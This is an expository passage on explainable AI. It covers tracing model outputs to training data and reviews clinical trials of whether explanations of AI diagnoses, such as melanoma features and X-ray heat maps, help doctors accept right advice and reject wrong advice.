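OLMoTrace (2025) makes the narrower claim that certain stretches of an output appear word for word in the training text. A match shows that the model could have learned the words from that document, but not that it did. The method also misses paraphrases.

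Suppose a model is asked how much aspirin to give a child with flu and replies, "Never give aspirin to a child with flu." Three training documents might compare as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Training document | Longest exact match | Similarity | Fall in the reply's score after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic newsletter, mostly about parking, that includes this sentence | 8 words | 0.70 | 0.00 |
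| An article on caring for a child with flu that never mentions aspirin | 5 words | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| A model answer about sleeping pills that starts with who must not take them | 1 word | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Matching selects the newsletter, but removing it changes nothing because hundreds of other documents give the same warning. Similarity selects the article, which could not have supplied the warning. The example about sleeping pills has the most influence because it taught the model to answer a question about doses with a warning. A search for similar text would miss this example, just as a search for similar images would have missed the dog images that helped Koh and Liang's network to recognise a fish.

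A publisher who suspects copying needs exact matches, while similar passages may be enough for a reader who wants to check the advice. A developer trying to remove a behaviour needs to know which training examples influenced it. In March, Guide Labs suggested using its search to find the source of harmful outputs, such as instructions for making a smoke bomb. Retraining without the guides that the search returns might still produce a model that writes the same instructions.

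## What doctors do with explanations of a diagnosis

A doctor who sees a network's diagnosis has to decide whether to accept it, and several trials have tested whether explanations help. In one, dermatologists saw explanations made of named features. In another, hospital clinicians saw heat maps, some of them from models that the researchers had deliberately biased.

### Named features for a suspected melanoma

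*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a network that distinguishes melanomas from nevi, or ordinary moles. For its training data, 14 dermatologists annotated 3,611 images with known diagnoses. They chose from a fixed list the features that explained each diagnosis, such as "grey patterns", and marked where each appeared.

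The network learned to predict these features, and it classifies a lesion as a melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma features. This makes it a concept bottleneck, like the knee network of Koh and colleagues, with a very simple second stage. Its accuracy, averaged over melanomas and moles, was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network. Each explanation lists the detected features, outlines the region that most influenced each one, and labels the evidence as strong or weak.

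The trial had 116 participants, nearly all of them dermatologists. Each diagnosed the same 14 lesions, half of them melanomas, in three rounds at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the network's diagnosis in the second, and saw its diagnosis and explanation in the third. The researchers did not tell them that the lesions were the same in every round.

Working alone, the doctors were right 66.2% of the time. The other two rounds compare as follows:

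| Measure | Verdict only | Explained verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the network | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the network was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in their own diagnosis (1 to 10) | about 7.5 | about 7.8 |
| Trust in the network's verdict (1 to 10) | about 6.7 | about 7.0 |

The network's diagnosis raised doctors' accuracy by six points. Adding an explanation raised it by less than one more point, which could easily be chance. With explanations, 52 doctors did better, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

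The increases in confidence and trust were statistically reliable but small. Chanda and colleagues report them as average increases of 12% and 18%, which look much larger than the changes in the table. Those percentages probably average the proportional change for each image. A rise from 2 to 4 would then count as 100%, but a fall from 4 to 2 as only −50%.

The doctors' trust was also about the same when the network was confident (6.95 on average) as when it was uncertain (6.96), even though the explanations showed the difference. When a doctor and the network agreed on a melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if the network's features matched those the doctor had picked in the first round. Doctors apparently trust reasons more when they resemble their own, which doesn't help them catch a mistake that they and the network both make.

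### Why more trust barely changed accuracy

Suppose the network is right in a share p of cases, and doctors agree with its right verdicts at a rate r and its wrong ones at a rate w. With only two possible diagnoses, a doctor who rejects a wrong verdict is right, so

accuracy = p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

If an explanation changes the two rates by Δr and Δw, then

change in accuracy = p × Δr − (1 − p) × Δw

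With p at about 0.81 in the melanoma trial, the agreement figures in the table imply that r rose from about 80.4% to 82.2% and w from 63.0% to 67.9%. The formula gives 0.81 × 1.8 − 0.19 × 4.9, or about half a percentage point, close to the reported gain of 0.9 percentage points. The doctors agreed with the network more often, including when it was wrong.

The increase in w could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points. The trial therefore doesn't prove that explanations made doctors more likely to accept errors.

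### A follow-up with a better result

A year later, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reported a clearer gain. In the study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 lesions, first with only the AI's verdict and then, at least two weeks later, with an explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. 34 dermatologists improved and 20 got worse. The average gain was less than half an additional correct diagnosis per doctor.

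The researchers suggest that this trial may have succeeded where the first had not because the network was more accurate, the doctors saw only its most confident explanation, and they did not have to rate their trust and confidence. However, the explained round always came second, so practice or closer attention may have contributed. The researchers doubt that doctors remembered the images, because radiology studies have found that doctors are poor at recognising images they have seen before. Giving half the doctors the explained round first would have been a better safeguard.

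The new network also has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, which let it learn from images without marked features. Its diagnosis therefore no longer has to follow from the features it detects. An explanation could have helped a doctor by drawing attention to a real grey pattern, whether or not the network had relied on it, so this help is not evidence that the explanation was faithful.

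Eye-tracking showed that doctors examined the screen more closely when they disagreed with the network, whether or not they were given explanations. With explanations, their gaze settled on an average of 22.7 points when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. Without explanations, the averages were 19.6 and 14.2.

### Heat maps from a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations expose a bad model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at each patient's chest X-rays and test results, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

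Each clinician judged two cases alone, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six came from a sound model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see explanations as well. Accuracy without any model was 73.0%, and the table shows the change from that level in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
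|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that explanations helped clinicians notice the bias. Even if the benefit is real, it recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy.

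Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, describe one biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model's prediction. This model's heat map could highlight areas of low bone density. To notice the bias, a clinician had to realise that the map was highlighting bone, that bone density reveals age, and that the prediction was based on age.

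The result therefore applies only partly to labelled concepts. A concept labelled "aged 80 or over" would make the problem explicit, and more clinicians might then reject the prediction. But a wrong label could hide the bias completely, as with the "stiff neck" unit that tracked emergency admissions. Even clear labels would not remove the clinicians' general tendency to follow the model, which lowered their accuracy by 11 points even without an explanation.

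A trial with brain scans had a result similar to that of the first melanoma trial. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons working alone were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. Only the first increase was statistically significant.

### Past cases and edited images

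Training images have had less testing with doctors. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, studied them in a project funded by DARPA, using a network that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on X-rays. Their method, Bayesian Teaching, shows four training images: one on which the network correctly found a pneumothorax, one on which it correctly found none, and one of each kind of mistake. It chooses a set of images D according to

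P(D given the verdict) ∝ P(verdict given D) × P(D)

The researchers drew 10,000 random sets of four images and fitted a copy of the network's final decision rule to each set. They then picked a set whose copy gave the same diagnosis for the new X-ray as the network, with near certainty. The chosen images are therefore the ones that best train a copy to reproduce the diagnosis, and they need not be the most influential or the most similar to the new X-ray.

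Seven radiology trainees and a medical student decided whether they would certify the network for images like the one they were shown. They certified it in 46 of the 64 cases where it was right (72%) and in 25 of the 64 where it was wrong (39%).

Folke and colleagues present this as evidence that their explanations produce appropriate trust. But every participant saw heat maps throughout, and adding the training images made no reliable difference. In 16 of the 25 cases where participants certified a wrong verdict, they said they agreed with it. They probably based most of their decisions on their own reading of the X-ray. With only eight participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the training images.

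There is even less evidence on whether edited images help doctors to diagnose patients. The dermatologists who named edits to skin images were auditing classifiers, not diagnosing patients. The same review of medical imaging describes a trial that randomly assigned 118 people to edited images or one of two kinds of heat map. Those shown edited images scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts, and satisfaction doesn't show that someone would catch a wrong diagnosis.

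### What DARPA's user studies found

Turek's briefing *Explainable AI (XAI)* reports on user studies of about 12,700 people for DARPA's explainable AI programme. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse. According to the briefing, explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong, especially in unusual cases.

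That last finding seems to conflict with the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, but the two are hard to compare because the briefing gives no effect sizes and covers many kinds of task. The results may differ because users can catch an error from an explanation only if they can see that the reason it gives is bad. Anyone can see that a bird's stomach is not a head, but a highlighted bone on a chest X-ray may look medically relevant.

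*Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium*, by one of the programme's teams, reports only limited benefits from showing fixed explanations beside answers, for example when teaching people to identify birds. Many other teams were getting better results when users could interact with the explanations. The paper's team then let users edit an explanation to change the system's behaviour.

How easily doctors can check an AI's output may matter too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that AI has helped doctors find more cancers in screening trials, where it marks a spot that they can quickly inspect. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with a language model reasoned no better than those without one, although the model did better alone. The review hypothesises that doctors couldn't easily tell when to accept the model's advice.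 If so, outlining a named feature on a mole is a promising way to explain a diagnosis, because a doctor can check whether the feature is there.

### Explanations with no content

An explanation may also persuade people even when it gives them no information. In a psychology experiment, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the reason was a rush, and 93% if it was the uninformative "because I have to make copies".

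*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebo explanations, such as a request for the mother's age and weight "because the algorithm takes them into account". A third saw real explanations, which mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

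| Group of ten | Said they trusted the algorithm | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2 | 0 |
| Placebo | 9 | 4 |
| Real explanation | 10 | 4 |

The groups were tiny and the stakes were low, so these figures are weak evidence about doctors. But the experiment does show a gap in the medical trials. If the control group sees no explanation, a gain in trust could come from the mere presence of a reason. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a placebo group, which the melanoma trials lacked, to separate the effect of the content.

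Placebo explanations can also serve as a control when measuring accuracy. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used language models rather than people as judges. They were right 45.0% of the time without explanations, 45.8% with placebos and 47.9% with real explanations, differences that could be due to chance.

People also use explanations to judge how accurate a system is, and they can be wrong. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-recognition experiment in which participants underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A doctor might reject a network's good advice because its explanation looks strange.

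### Counting right and wrong advice separately

A good measure has to show whether people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Overall agreement and trust questionnaires can't show this. Accuracy can also mislead if the AI is nearly always right, because an explanation that persuades doctors to accept everything will then improve their results. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a study that included only correct advice, a limitation its authors acknowledge, so the results can't show whether participants judged the advice better or just followed it more often.

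It also helps to record the doctor's own answer before showing the AI's advice. If the two already match, agreement afterwards doesn't show that the doctor relied on the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore looks only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. It measures over-reliance (switching to a wrong answer) and under-reliance (refusing to switch to a right one).

Suppose that a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 cases with two possible diagnoses. The AI is right in 60 and the doctor in 40. The invented figures below compare two explanations with none:

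| Explanation | Switches when the AI is right (of 60) | Switches when the AI is wrong (of 40) | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Persuasive | 42 | 22 | 60 |
| Informative | 42 | 4 | 78 |

The persuasive explanation makes the doctor follow the AI in 64 cases instead of 40, but the number of correct answers stays the same. With the informative explanation, the doctor follows the AI in 46 cases and gets far better results. In a trial that measured only how often doctors followed the AI, the persuasive explanation would wrongly appear better.

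Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, kept right and wrong advice apart in an experiment with language models. They recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people, and their published scores imply these rates of acceptance:

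| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. That is slightly too harsh, since the argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 5. But only arguments on both sides clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, and even this result is tentative, because each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements.

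They also report "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was lowest with arguments on both sides, at 41%, and highest with no explanation, at 47%. This measure depends on how often the AI errs. Someone who accepts 75% of right answers and 58% of wrong ones has a false trust of 44% if half the answers are wrong, but only 8% if a tenth are. Reporting the two acceptance rates is a safer way to compare explanations across hospitals or models.

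An explanation of a network's diagnosis could list the features that suggest melanoma beside those that suggest a harmless mole. In a test of this list, doctors would first give their own diagnosis, then see the network's diagnosis with the list, a one-sided explanation, a placebo explanation or no explanation. The test would need to include enough wrong diagnoses from the network to show whether the list helps doctors reject them.
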